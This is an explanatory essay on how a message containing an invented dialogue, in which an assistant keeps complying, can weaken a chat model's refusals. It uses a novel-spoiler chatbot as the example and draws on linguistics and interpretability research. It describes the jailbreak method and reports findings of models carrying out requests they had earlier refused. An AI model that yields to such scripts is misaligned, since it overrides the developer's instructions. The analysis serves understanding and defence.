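# Why a Simulated Conversation in One Message Can Weaken an AI Model's Refusals

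## How a chat model reads a conversation and where refusals come from

A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained to play the assistant in a conversation. ChatGPT and Claude both run on chat models. A *refusal* is a reply in which the model declines a request because of its training or instructions, not because it lacks the ability. A model that refuses a question when it is asked alone may answer it when the same message also contains a *simulated history*, an invented dialogue written as if it had taken place, in which an assistant has already been answering similar questions.

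A publisher might run a chatbot on its website and instruct it to chat about the publisher's novels but never reveal how they end. When a reader asks who the murderer is in a new mystery, the bot politely declines. A second reader asks the same question at the end of a message that is mostly a made-up script, in which somebody asks about one novel after another and the bot gives away each ending. If the bot now names the murderer, something about the script has changed its reply, since the instruction and the question are the same and the second reader has offered no reason for an exception.

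### From turns to tokens

On a screen, a chat looks like two parties taking turns, a *turn* being what one party contributes before the other replies. The model receives the whole chat as a single sequence of *tokens*, the words and pieces of words into which software splits text for a language model, and it continues that sequence. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models, presents as the critical insight for understanding chat models that a chat is still a sequence of tokens to continue, although training on conversations changes which continuations are likely.

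The application behind the chat keeps a list of messages, each with a role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, lists the roles as system (OpenAI itself), developer (whoever builds the application, here the publisher), user, assistant and tool. The application, not the model, sets these roles. A small program called a chat template then joins the messages into one text and attaches a *role tag* to each, showing who or what the words come from. After the last message, it usually adds the tag that opens an assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Hugging Face warns that without this final tag, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

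At each step, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until it draws a token that ends the turn. When the reader writes back, the application adds the bot's reply and the reader's new message to its list, and the template rebuilds the whole text from the start.

Role tags differ from model to model. Even two models built from the same base model can use different tags, and either would perform far worse with the other's. Many developers reserve special tokens for these tags. The 201,088-token vocabulary in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) includes some tokens that exist only to mark the chat format, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes special tokens around system, developer, user and assistant messages. *Apertus 1.5* reserves tokens because ordinary brackets, which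 earlier marked tool results, merge with neighbouring characters into hundreds of different tokens, so training software cannot reliably find them. The small models in *HobbyLM* (2026) instead use plain-text role markers, which are made of the same tokens as all other text.

### A past that exists only as text

The model keeps nothing between replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes the interface as stateless by default, meaning that the developer's software sends the full history with every request. Anthropic is also testing an option that stores the conversation briefly on its own servers, and providers can avoid repeating work by caching the computation for text the model has already processed. Neither gives the model any recollection of the exchange apart from the text. In products with a "memory" feature, software typically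 fetches stored notes and adds them to the input as text. The input may also contain less of the conversation than the user remembers, because ChatGPT conversations sometimes grow too long for the model to process, and OpenAI then truncates them, perhaps without the user's knowledge.

A consequence follows that is easy to state and slightly odd to think about. Write *x* for the whole token sequence that the model receives and *r* = (*r*₁, …, *r*ₘ) for a reply of *m* tokens. The probability of that reply is a product of one-token steps:

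P(*r* | *x*) = P(*r*₁ | *x*) · P(*r*₂ | *x*, *r*₁) · … · P(*r*ₘ | *x*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₘ₋₁)

The right-hand side depends only on *x*, the reply so far, and the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training. No term records whether the conversation in *x* took place, so if a real exchange and an invented one produce the same token sequence, the model has the same distribution of replies to both.

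Developers can create this situation at will. Anthropic tells them that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude", and OpenAI also lets them send assistant messages that its model never generated. For its newer models, Anthropic rejects requests that end with the beginning of the assistant's own reply for the model to complete. Anyone with access to the interface can still write the earlier assistant turns.

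The argument is about the distribution of possible replies, so two runs on the same input can still give different replies. Most of that variation comes from the random draw of tokens. Some remains even when the software always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this remaining variation to the load on the server. A busy server processes more requests at once, which changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers and therefore how the results are rounded. No information passes from one request to another, so the model cannot use this variation to tell whether an earlier exchange occurred.

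All this applies to identical sequences, and the second reader's script produces a different sequence from a real conversation. If the bot had really given away those endings, each of its replies would appear under an assistant tag. The whole script instead sits in the user's turn, under the user's tag, and the names it gives its speakers are ordinary text. (With a model like HobbyLM, where the tags are ordinary text too, this difference can disappear.) Another difference is that the reader wrote the bot's lines and may have imitated its style poorly. Genuine replies from recent models can also include blocks of the model's own reasoning, which Anthropic asks developers to send back unchanged and which a script will normally lack.

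Measuring how much these differences matter requires comparing single messages with real sequences of turns. The role tag alone may not determine how a model reads a passage. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that a model's internal representation of who is speaking follows the style of a text more than its tag. The effect of the tag can still be tested cleanly. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) kept a passage identical byte for byte and changed only the tag around it, across model families whose tags are entirely different token sequences.

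Under OpenAI's rules for ranking instructions by authority, the script should have no effect. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and assistant messages and text quoted inside another message carry no authority. The publisher's ban therefore applies whatever the reader pastes in, and it would apply even if the bot had revealed an ending earlier.

### Training a model to refuse

The gap between a model's rules and its behaviour has to do with how the model learns to refuse. It first learns to continue all kinds of documents by training on a huge body of text. Developers then train it on conversations in the chat format, including examples of the kinds of requests they want it to decline, paired with refusals. Many add preference optimisation, in which people or other models compare alternative replies and training makes the preferred one more likely. Each stage adjusts the same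 weights that produce every other reply. The model refuses because training has made refusals more likely after certain inputs. It contains no list of forbidden subjects, although a provider may put separate filters around it.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training can never cover every context in which people will use a model, and that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new context. It also separates hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, from defaults, which they can.

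The publisher's ban belongs with neither, because training gave the model a general habit of following the developer's instructions, not a specific habit of keeping the endings of novels secret. The same model on a study-guide website might reveal them freely. The ban is a line of text near the top of the token sequence, and the reader's script is more text further down. The bot's refusal therefore depends on the ban influencing its response more than the script does.

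It is also a matter of degree. If *R* is the set of all replies that count as refusals, then

P(refusal | *x*) = the sum of P(*r* | *x*) over every *r* in *R*,

and since each term depends on the whole of *x*, the sum does too. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how far from certain refusal can be. Larsen put 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, small by current standards, and sampled each request under 20 settings that varied the amount of randomness and the random seed. Another model sorted the replies into refusal, partial help and full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 per cent of requests changed category at least once, with no change to a word of the input.

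Larsen called a request unstable when fewer than 16 of its 20 replies fell into the same category. By that definition, 89 per cent of the requests about copyrighted material were unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. Each model's replies were also less stable on the requests it granted more often. A script could therefore change the reply a reader sees to a borderline request by shifting the odds modestly, without having to overturn a firm refusal. For one of the models, a single sample matched the majority verdict only 92.5 per cent of the time, so one refusal without the script and one answer with it would be very weak evidence of such a shift.

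Text that accumulates in a conversation can also change how likely a model is to refuse. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools over long tasks, measures how often a model that has refused a safety-critical request later carries it out. Claude Opus 4.6 did so after 8 per cent of its refusals and Mistral Large 3 after 60 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at or below 10 per cent. The model's weights don't change during such a task, but the sequence grows, and for some models an earlier refusal does little to prevent later compliance.

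### What refusal looks like inside the model

In 2024 it seemed that refusal might have a very simple internal basis. As a model processes text, each token has at each layer an *activation*, a long list of numbers that one can treat as a point in a space of many dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded activations just after the end of a request, averaged them over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

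**r** = (mean activation, harmful) − (mean activation, harmless)

The researchers computed this difference at many layers and positions and kept the candidate that worked best in trials. When they erased the component along **r** from every activation, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing. Adding **r** made models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. The result held in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

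Later papers use the same method but find more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Pushing a model along any of them has much the same effect on how often it refuses, and the directions differ more in how they make the model decline. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also finds distinct directions for refusals due to ignorance and refusals for safety, and adding one or the other changes the reason the model gives. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) also covers questions too ambiguous to answer, and derives each direction from pairs of prompts that differ only in the relevant feature.

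The study closest to simulated conversations examines how context affects refusals. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models the same harmful requests in ordinary conversation and in a setting where the models could act through software tools. All eight refused less often in the tool setting. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 94 to 10 per cent, while Gemma-4-12B's fell only from 94 to 78 per cent. Part of the drop appeared even when the models could see the tools but were told to answer in prose.

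The models still registered the requests as harmful when they had tools. A direction that separated harmful from benign requests in conversation also separated them in the tool setting, scoring between 0.76 and 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the threshold, the level of registered harm at which a model becomes more likely to refuse than to comply, was higher with tools in every model. The comparison is limited because the wording and the scoring of replies differed somewhat between the two settings, and the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could. They also could not say which stage of training produces the effect, and they did not test simulated histories. Still, the results show that context can lower refusal while the information that ought to trigger it stays in place. The same could be true of the publisher's bot, which may register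 that the reader is after an ending and reveal it anyway.

There are five explanations of how a script could have that effect, three from the study of language and two from machine learning. The first is based on *common ground*, which is what the parties to a conversation take for granted together. The script makes it look as if the bot and the reader have already agreed that endings may be told. The second is based on *presupposition*, which is something an utterance takes for granted without asserting it. The final question makes sense as the next in the series only if telling endings is allowed, so a cooperative listener assumes that it is. The third is based on *footing*, the stance a speaker takes towards the words spoken. The model treats the bot's scripted lines as its own earlier words, although the reader wrote them. The fourth is *in-context learning*, a change in behaviour caused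 by examples in the input with no change to the weights. Each ending in the script is an example of how to reply, and makes the model more likely to give another. The fifth is persuasion, in which the script works as an argument or as testimony and changes what the model will state to be true, including about its own rules.

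## Common ground: the transcript as a record of agreement

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (Bart Geurts, 2024) opens with a pair of cases. In the first, Betty emails Fred and Barney separately to say that she will be in town tomorrow. Both men know that she is coming, but neither knows that the other knows. In the second, she emails them jointly, so each can mention her visit to the other without explanation. Only the joint email makes her visit common ground between the two men.

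Speakers constantly rely on common ground. A reader who has discussed several mysteries with the publisher's bot can ask "And in this one?", and the earlier turns make the question clear. According to the common-ground explanation, a script exploits this same reliance on earlier turns, so the bot answers the final question as if it had made the agreement the script appears to show.

### Proposing and accepting

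The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave the idea its best-known formal version in the 1970s. Take all the ways the world might be that fit what the parties have accepted so far, and call that set *C*. An assertion is a proposal to make *C* smaller. If Betty and Barney agree that today will be dry but have not settled whether it will be warm enough to swim, *C* contains some warm days and some cold ones. Betty then reports that the afternoon will be warm enough. If Barney accepts this, the cold days drop out:

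*C*(new) = *C* ∩ *p*,

where *p* is the set of possible worlds in which the claim is true. If he objects, the cold days stay in, and all that the two have added to their common ground is that Betty made the claim.

Accepting a claim does not require believing it. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, counts a proposition as common ground when everyone in the group accepts it for the purpose of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. To accept a proposition is to treat it as true for some reason, and belief is only the simplest reason. For example, Alice tells Bob at a cocktail party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the glass contains Perrier, but he doesn't correct her because the drink doesn't matter to the conversation. They go on calling him "the man with the martini", although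 Bob does not believe the man is drinking one.

This makes the explanation easier to defend, because the bot only has to treat the ban as lifted for the length of the chat, without "believing" that the publisher has lifted it, much as Bob does with the martini.

Stalnaker's definition also requires everyone to believe that everyone accepts the proposition. The script doesn't meet this requirement, because the reader wrote the bot's lines and so has no grounds for believing that the bot accepted anything. At most, the two are in what Stalnaker calls a defective context, in which the parties presuppose different things. Usually somebody notices the mismatch and either corrects it or goes along with it, as Bob did. Here only the reader is sure to know about the mismatch, and the reader wants it to last.

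### How speakers know that something has been accepted

The psychologist Herbert Clark and several colleagues divide each contribution to a conversation into a presentation phase, in which one person offers an utterance, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) discusses an exchange in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She checks by repeating "have a car?", he says yes, and she then answers that they do not. Alan had spoken the whole question at the start, but he had not succeeded in asking it until Barbara showed that she had understood.

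Clark and Brennan call this work *grounding*. The parties continue until they both believe the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. A telephone number, for example, usually takes more checking than a remark about the weather.

Most acceptance is much less visible than Barbara's. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a Collaborative Process*, looked at how two people settle on a way of referring to something. One offers a noun phrase, and the pair repair, expand or replace it until both accept it. They prefer the exchange that takes the least effort, in which the speaker offers a simple phrase and the listener accepts it by letting the next contribution begin. This counts as acceptance because the listener could have stopped that contribution.

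The script looks like a record of agreement, but no agreement took place. One person wrote every question and answer, including the follow-up questions that make the answers look accepted. Wherever the bot might have declined, that person wrote a reply in which it didn't.

A little arithmetic shows how much evidence this removes. Suppose the bot would refuse each request for an ending with probability *q*, whatever came before. A real conversation would then contain *n* such requests and no refusals with probability

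(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q* is 0.9 and *n* is 5, that is one chance in 100,000. Anyone who came across a genuine transcript of this kind could reasonably conclude that the bot was less strict than they had thought, or that somebody had changed its instructions. An invented transcript supports neither conclusion, because the reader can write five compliant answers just as easily whether *q* is 0.9 or zero. (In a real chat the probability would shift from turn to turn, which changes the figure but not the argument.)

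Clark (1996), in the chapter *Common Ground* of *Using Language*, gives a more exact way to locate the fault. Following the philosopher David Lewis, Clark treats a proposition *p* as common ground in a group when there is some basis *b* such that:

1. everyone in the group has information that *b* holds;
2. *b* indicates to everyone that everyone has this information;
3. *b* indicates to everyone that *p*.

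In Clark's example, a father and son examine a conch shell together on a beach. The scene is the basis for their common ground, because each can see the shell and can see that the other sees it. An explicit agreement to meet at eight works the same way, with the agreement itself as the basis.

The basis in the reader's message could be one of two things, but neither makes it common ground that endings may be told. The first is that the bot gave this reader those endings, which fails the first condition because the reader knows this never happened. The second is that the message contains a dialogue in which a bot gives away endings. Both parties can have that information, but it indicates only that somebody wrote such a dialogue. On this explanation, the bot mistakenly treats the presence of the dialogue as if it were the event the dialogue depicts.

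People have some protection against that mistake. Clark proposes that they judge what is common ground by consulting a kind of mental diary of what they have done and seen with others. The diary is incomplete. *Remembering Conversation in Group Settings* (Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people recalled, a week later, 16.7 per cent of their own contributions to a conversation and 12.7 per cent of their partner's. Still, most people would notice if someone handed them the transcript of a whole conversation they had never had. The model has only the token sequence as a record, and the person who sent the message wrote part of it.

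The protection does not always work for people either. Clark describes an experiment in which Kingsbury, a Harvard student, stopped pedestrians in Boston and asked the way to a nearby department store. When he used a local accent, they gave short, practical directions. When he used a rural Missouri accent, they gave longer ones with more landmarks, just as they did when he said he was from out of town. The pedestrians relied on evidence that Kingsbury had manufactured, and they had no reason to check it, since needlessly long directions do little harm. By the standard of "well enough for current purposes", a bot should have much better evidence before it sets aside its instructions.

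### Commitments without beliefs

The definitions so far depend on what people believe about one another, which is a problem when one party is a language model. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether such a model believes anything. If it does not, on Stalnaker's definition it never has common ground with anyone, even in a genuine conversation, and a script could hardly create the illusion of more common ground.

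Geurts describes an alternative that doesn't rely on mental states. He treats talking as a way of creating and changing commitments, which are social relations between people. When a passenger gets into a taxi, the driver becomes committed to taking the passenger somewhere and the passenger becomes committed to paying, whatever either is thinking. *Cxy*(*p*) means that *x* has a commitment to *y* to the truth of *p*. If Fred tells Barney that he saw a squirrel on the roof, Fred takes on such a commitment to Barney. Barney may then share it by taking on the same commitment to Fred. If he instead says that he has never seen a squirrel in the neighbourhood, he accepts only that Fred has the commitment.

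Geurts adds a principle called Acceptance:

if *Cxy*(*p*), then *Cyx*(*Cxy*(*p*)).

In words, Fred cannot have a commitment to Barney unless Barney accepts that Fred has it. Barney's acceptance is itself a commitment to Fred, so the principle applies again and gives *Cxy*(*Cyx*(*Cxy*(*p*))), and so on without end. An endless series is less of a problem for commitments than for beliefs, because nobody has to think about each commitment, just as a person can owe money without remembering the debt. So if two parties share a commitment to *p*, they also have common ground that *p*.

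Promises follow the same principle. If Fred says he will mow the lawn and Wilma replies that he must be joking, he has made no promise she can hold him to, because a commitment requires an act by one party and some form of acceptance by the other.

On this account, the publisher's bot has made no commitment to the reader, because none of the acts in the script are its own. This conclusion does not depend on what the model believes. The same approach lets people say what a chatbot has and has not agreed to in a genuine conversation, and hold its operator to it, even though people still disagree about whether machines have beliefs.

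Commitments determine what the model may properly do, but the question here is what it will do. To explain its behaviour, we also have to claim that training on human conversation has made the model continue a dialogue roughly as people do when their earlier words bind them, even when the model did not write the earlier words. This causal claim about a particular piece of software needs separate evidence.

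### The position of an overhearer

In *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers* (1989), Schober and Clark tested whether listeners who take part in a conversation understand it better than listeners who hear every word but don't take part. One person told another how to arrange twelve abstract figures, while a third person listened from the beginning and tried to arrange the same figures. The two who talked were strangers, so they had no private history to draw on. The addressees still arranged the figures more accurately than the overhearers did.

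Overhearers who could stop and restart a recording did no better, so lack of time probably doesn't explain why they understand less than addressees. Grounding is a better explanation. The speaker keeps explaining until the addressee has understood, and then moves on, even if someone else is still puzzled. An overhearer who can't see why a figure resembles a chicken can't ask, as an addressee could, and has to hope that someone else asks the right question.

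Brown-Schmidt and colleagues found that people also remembered less of a conversation they had overheard than of those they had taken part in. In each of 20 groups of three, two people talked for five minutes while the third sat just as close and played chess against a computer. They rotated roles over three conversations, then watched a 20-minute film before taking a surprise memory test. The chess makes the result harder to interpret, since distraction alone could have harmed the overhearers' memory. Schober and Clark's overhearers worked on the same task as the addressees, so that experiment is better evidence of the effect of exclusion itself.

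A model reading a scripted conversation is like an overhearer who has been told they took part. It can see every word but had no chance to interrupt. In one respect it is worse off than the overhearers in the experiment, who heard a real addressee raise real difficulties. The script had no real addressee, so a misunderstanding or an objection appears only if the script's author chose to write one.

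The comparison is limited because Schober and Clark measured how well people understood descriptions, not whether they felt bound by an agreement they had overheard. If anything, their result suggests that overhearers, who can't ask questions, should be less sure of what the others agreed on and more inclined to check before acting on it.

### Models that do not check

Language models have tended to write as though common ground already exists, without checking. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2024), Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues took conversations between people, had models write the next turn at various points, and counted grounding acts such as clarifying questions, acknowledgements and follow-up questions. The models' turns were 77.5 per cent less likely than the human turns to contain a grounding act.

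That figure describes models that are now several generations old and may not hold for current ones. Another of the paper's findings is that preference optimisation on the data then in use made grounding acts rarer. This may be because people who compare single replies tend to prefer one that answers immediately to one that asks a question first. If so, a training stage that can make a model more likely to refuse can also make it less likely to ask what the user means or whether something really happened.

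A follow-up by Shaikh and other colleagues, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), examined logs of people using AI assistants. The assistants were three times less likely than people to start a clarification and sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request. Grounding failures early in a conversation also predicted later breakdowns.

Neither paper tested simulated histories, but their results fit the explanation. A bot that usually checks for common ground might tell the reader that it has no record of giving away those endings. If it presumes common ground instead, it will continue from the point the text appears to have reached.

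The bot's failure to ask about the agreement is weak evidence about why it carries on, because a model would fail to ask whether it wrongly assumed an agreement or was not influenced by agreement. Separating these explanations would require changing what the model can tell about the agreement while leaving the rest of the script alone. The publisher could add a line to the bot's instructions saying that any dialogue pasted into a message is the reader's own invention. If the script works by creating apparent common ground, that line should remove most of its effect, because the model would lose its basis for assuming an agreement, but the effect could largely survive if the script works by supplying examples of how to reply, since those examples would still be there.

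### One agreement or many

The common-ground explanation is strongest at explaining how a model builds on the text it is given. The final question in the script is short and depends on the earlier ones, and the bot's reply continues the conversation as a participant's would.

Even this may overstate the role of common ground. Geurts points out that people understand plenty of text with little or no common ground. Someone who picks up an anonymous pamphlet two years after it was written can follow the argument, though neither reader nor author knows who the other is. The same is true of linguists' made-up examples. Anyone can tell who "he" and "it" are in "Pedro owns a donkey. He beats it", although nobody has agreed on anything about Pedro. Geurts admits to having no explanation for this. A model could therefore use the script to interpret the last question without treating the script as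 an agreement, and still refuse.

The number of exchanges is a harder problem. Experiments with long simulated histories find that their effect keeps growing as the examples accumulate. In Stalnaker's model, accepting the same proposition a second time changes nothing:

(*C* ∩ *p*) ∩ *p* = *C* ∩ *p*.

If the first scripted answer establishes that telling endings is allowed, later answers remove no further possibilities from the set. A script with one exchange should therefore work about as well as a script with many.

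A defender can cite Clark, who holds that people judge the quality of the evidence for each piece of common ground, and that a piece can be anywhere from very unlikely to almost certain. Ten answers would then be stronger evidence of a policy than one, which might be a slip. This does predict that the effect grows with the number of answers, but more slowly as the bot approaches certainty. It also treats the answers as separate pieces of evidence. Ten real answers would come from ten occasions on which the bot could have refused, while ten scripted ones come from one person on one occasion. A listener who kept track of where the evidence came from would give the tenth scripted answer very little weight.

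Another defence is that each exchange adds something new to the common ground, namely that the bot may reveal the ending of one more novel. The common ground does grow this way, but the new mystery is not among those novels. The bot has to generalise from them to the new one, and the definition of common ground does not determine how strongly each past case should count.

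## Presupposition: how a request can shift what counts as allowed

The common-ground explanation does not cover how the bot gets from the novels in the script to one that isn't there. According to the presupposition explanation, the reader's last question supplies that step. Suppose the message ends with "And what's the next ending?" This question presupposes, without stating it, that the bot may give endings away. If the bot simply answers, it accepts that presupposition.

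### What an utterance takes for granted

Roberts illustrates presupposition in *Accommodation in a language game* with the sentence "Susan regrets that she bought a ferret". The sentence asserts that Susan has a regret and presupposes that she bought a ferret. The usual test for a presupposition is whether it remains when the sentence is denied, turned into a question or put after "if". Neither "Susan doesn't regret that she bought a ferret" nor "Does Susan regret that she bought a ferret?" asserts that she has a regret, but both still presuppose that she bought a ferret.

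Linguists call a word or construction that creates a presupposition a *trigger*. "Stopped" is the trigger in "Mary has stopped smoking", which presupposes that Mary used to smoke. "My car wouldn't start" presupposes that the speaker has a car, and "Even George could win" presupposes that George is not one of the favourites.

Listeners find it harder to dispute what a sentence presupposes than what it asserts. Abbott (2006), in *Unaccommodating presuppositions*, compares "The date Mary gave up smoking was May 13" with "On May 13, Mary gave up smoking". A listener who rejects the first sentence disputes the date but implicitly accepts that Mary gave up smoking, which a listener can reject the second without accepting. To dispute a presupposition, a listener has to interrupt with something like "Wait a minute, I didn't know she had given up".

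### Lewis's rule and the conversational score

A colleague you hardly know arrives late for a meeting and apologises that her car wouldn't start. You had no idea that she owned a car, but you don't stop her to say so. You assume that she does and carry on. Kissine and Pantazi (2021), in *Pragmatic Accommodation*, use this case to illustrate a rule from Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*. In slightly simpler words, the rule is:

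*If someone says something at time t that is acceptable only given presupposition P, and the parties were not presupposing P just before t, then P comes into existence at t, other things being equal and within certain limits.*

Lewis called this *accommodation*. He did not specify what "other things being equal" and "within certain limits" mean, but he did add the condition that nobody objects. If a listener replies "What do you mean, *even* George?", the presupposition does not take hold. The rule also explains why "All Fred's children are asleep, and Fred has children" sounds odd. The first half already creates the presupposition that Fred has children, so the second half adds nothing.

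Lewis thought of presuppositions as one part of a *conversational score*, which he compared to the score in baseball. He counted seven numbers in a baseball score: each team's runs, the half, the inning, the strikes, the balls and the outs. These determine which moves are correct at any moment. The score of a conversation likewise includes what the parties presuppose, which objects are most prominent, how precisely they are speaking and which actions are permissible.

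Baseball has no accommodation. A batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, and walking there does not create the fourth ball that would have made it correct. In a conversation, the score tends to change so that whatever people say counts as correct play. Write *s* for one component of the score and *R* for the range of values that would make an utterance acceptable. If *s* is outside *R* when somebody speaks, and certain further conditions hold, then

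*s*(new) ∈ *R*.

The formula says that *s* ends up somewhere in *R*, but not where.

### Who can move the boundary of the permissible

Lewis's second example concerns permission. He imagines a master and a slave who are both willing to let the master control the slave by speaking. At any moment, some of the slave's possible actions are permissible and others are not. If the master says that an impermissible action is permissible, the boundary between the two moves outward to make the statement true, and it moves inward if the master says that a permissible action is impermissible.

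When the master says that the slave may rest today, saying so makes it true. If a visitor says the same thing, it is an ordinary report, which is true or false depending on what the slave was already allowed to do.

Lewis points out a gap in the rule. Suppose the master says that *some* of the day's chores may wait, when until then none could. Some chores must now be optional, but the rule doesn't determine which. Lewis suggests the ones that were closest to being permissible beforehand. That requires a ranking of forbidden actions by how nearly permissible they are, and further rules for how the ranking changes as people talk. If the publisher told its bot that it could reveal some endings, the rule would not determine whether the new mystery's ending was among them.

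The reader's final question raises a different difficulty, because neither of the two triggers in "the next ending" presupposes that the bot may reveal anything. "The ending" presupposes that the novel has one, which is true and harmless, and "next" presupposes a series of endings that this one would continue.

The presupposition of permission has to come from the act of asking. People normally ask for things they think the other party is free to give. *Accommodated authority*, a 2022 article in the journal *Analysis*, argues that the conditions for performing a speech act properly can be recast as presuppositions. It also argues that speakers can give their listeners authority by acting as if the listeners already had it, provided the listeners play along. On this view, the reader treats the bot as entitled to reveal endings, and the bot accepts that role by answering.

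However, the reader who asked without a script treated the bot the same way, and the bot declined. So the script must add something the request lacks.

Among other things, the script adds a series for "next" to refer to. Some triggers refer back to earlier conversation, and accommodation can rarely make up for it if it's missing. Roberts discusses an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, "Tonight, John is having dinner in New York, too". Everyone knows that many other people are having dinner in New York, but the sentence still sounds wrong unless the conversation has already mentioned one of them. Listeners can assume an unstated fact, such as that a colleague has a car, but they can't decide that an earlier part of the conversation took place. Without the script, the bot probably couldn't tell what series "What's the next ending?" refers to.

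The word "next" makes sense after a written series of exchanges, whether or not they happened. The script lets the bot understand the question, but it doesn't make it true that this bot has been giving away endings.

The permissibility rule doesn't help the reader either, because it lets only the party in command move the boundary, and in the example that is the publisher. A reader who wrote "You may reveal endings now" would be in the visitor's position. The script doesn't even contain a statement about what is allowed, only a bot that keeps answering.

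### From what the bot does to what it may do

One could infer permission from the bot's conduct in the script, either because the conduct *presupposes* permission or because it is *evidence* of permission.

Langton (2015), in *How to Get a Norm from a Speech Act*, supplies most of the theory behind the presupposition route. She uses an example from the philosopher Richmond Thomason in which a group can't decide where to eat. Someone takes charge, asks for suggestions, picks a restaurant and sends another person to find two cabs. She has no authority at first, but she acts as if she does, and because nobody objects, she becomes the leader. In Langton's account, the others first accommodate the authority that the speaker presupposes, and that authority then allows the speaker's words to create obligations.

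Speakers can also borrow authority from elsewhere. A parent who announces that it is tidy-up time when the big hand gets to twelve presents the rule as coming from the clock. A father who tells his son that boys don't cry is giving an order whose authority comes from a supposed social practice. Permissions can work the same way. Presenting some behaviour as "what we do around here" can make it acceptable. Langton thinks this is more powerful when the speaker presupposes the practice than when the speaker asserts it, because the practice then seems to be common knowledge.

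The script presents giving away endings as a practice of this kind. Each question assumes that the next ending is available, each answer confirms it, and nobody in the dialogue finds this strange. If the bot accepts this, it treats the apparent practice as permission that the reader has no authority to give.

Accommodation depends on nobody objecting, and this condition is the weak point. Thomason's diners could have spoken up, so their silence meant something, but silence in the script doesn't mean the same thing because the reader wrote every line. The publisher takes no part in the conversation, but its ban appears at the start of the token sequence, and if that counts as an objection made in advance, accommodation should never begin.

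McGowan (2004), in *Conversational Exercitives*, describes how speakers can change what is allowed in a conversation without having any authority. Suppose a woman mentions her children, and she and a friend go on to discuss pre-schools and paediatricians. It would then be improper in that conversation for the friend to ask whether she has children. McGowan argues that every remark that triggers accommodation changes what the parties can properly say next, whoever makes it and whether or not they notice. She contrasts this with ordinary rule-making, in which the president of Wellesley College can ban loud music in the dormitories after 11 p.m. but a student who says the same words cannot.

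The publisher's ban resembles the dormitory rule, so a string of scripted answers cannot lift it. Those answers can still make the ban harder to follow, because a refusal would fit awkwardly after them. This weaker version of the explanation is easier to defend, since it doesn't require the bot to treat the ban as lifted.

On the evidence route, the bot infers something from the script about where the boundary already lies, but an invented script doesn't support that inference, because the reader could have written it whatever the bot's rules were. By contrast, a driver who sees a row of parked cars on an unfamiliar street may reasonably infer that parking is allowed. The bot has also been given the ban, so it is more like a driver who can read a "No parking" sign and learns from the parked cars only that people ignore it.

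The presupposition route is stronger than the evidence route, though neither gives the bot a good reason to answer. Presupposition does not depend on the scripted conduct having happened, and it could change what is allowed, whereas evidence can only show what was already allowed.

Like the common-ground explanation, the presupposition explanation has trouble accounting for the effect of long scripts, because repeating a presupposition changes nothing. Langton's idea of a practice helps only a little. Several answers may be needed to make "what we do around here" believable, but further exchanges should then make little difference.

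Researchers could measure how much the final question contributes by keeping the script the same and varying only the last line. In some versions it would continue the series, and in others it would ask about the new novel as a separate matter. If the model complied much more often when the question continued the series, that would support the presupposition explanation. If it complied equally often in both versions, the effect would come mostly from the scripted answers and very little from the wording of the request.

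### When accommodation should fail

Linguists disagree about what accommodation is, and their disagreement affects whether the bot's behaviour counts as an example of it.

Abbott argues that accommodation, if used freely, undermines the theory it was meant to defend. The theory requires a presupposition to be in the common ground, but if listeners can add it whenever it is missing, that requirement rules out almost nothing. She also says Lewis's rule makes the process look "somewhat magical". Her examples include letters of the form "We regret to inform you that your insurance policy is hereby cancelled", in which the presupposed part, the cancellation, is the news.

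Abbott's alternative starts from the fact that one sentence usually expresses several propositions. The grammar presents one of them for the listener to accept or deny. The rest are presuppositions, which the speaker expects the listener to accept without question. In the example, the reader's last question is about how the novel ends. It presupposes that the bot may reveal the ending, so a reply that raises whether it may has to change the subject.

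von Fintel (2006), in *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?*, defends the common-ground theory by looking more closely at timing. When Phoebe says that she has to pick up her cat from the vet, her listeners need not have known about the cat before she spoke. They need to be assuming that she has one by the time they add her statement to the common ground. Hearing the sentence tells them what she takes for granted, and they can start taking it for granted too. No magic is necessary.

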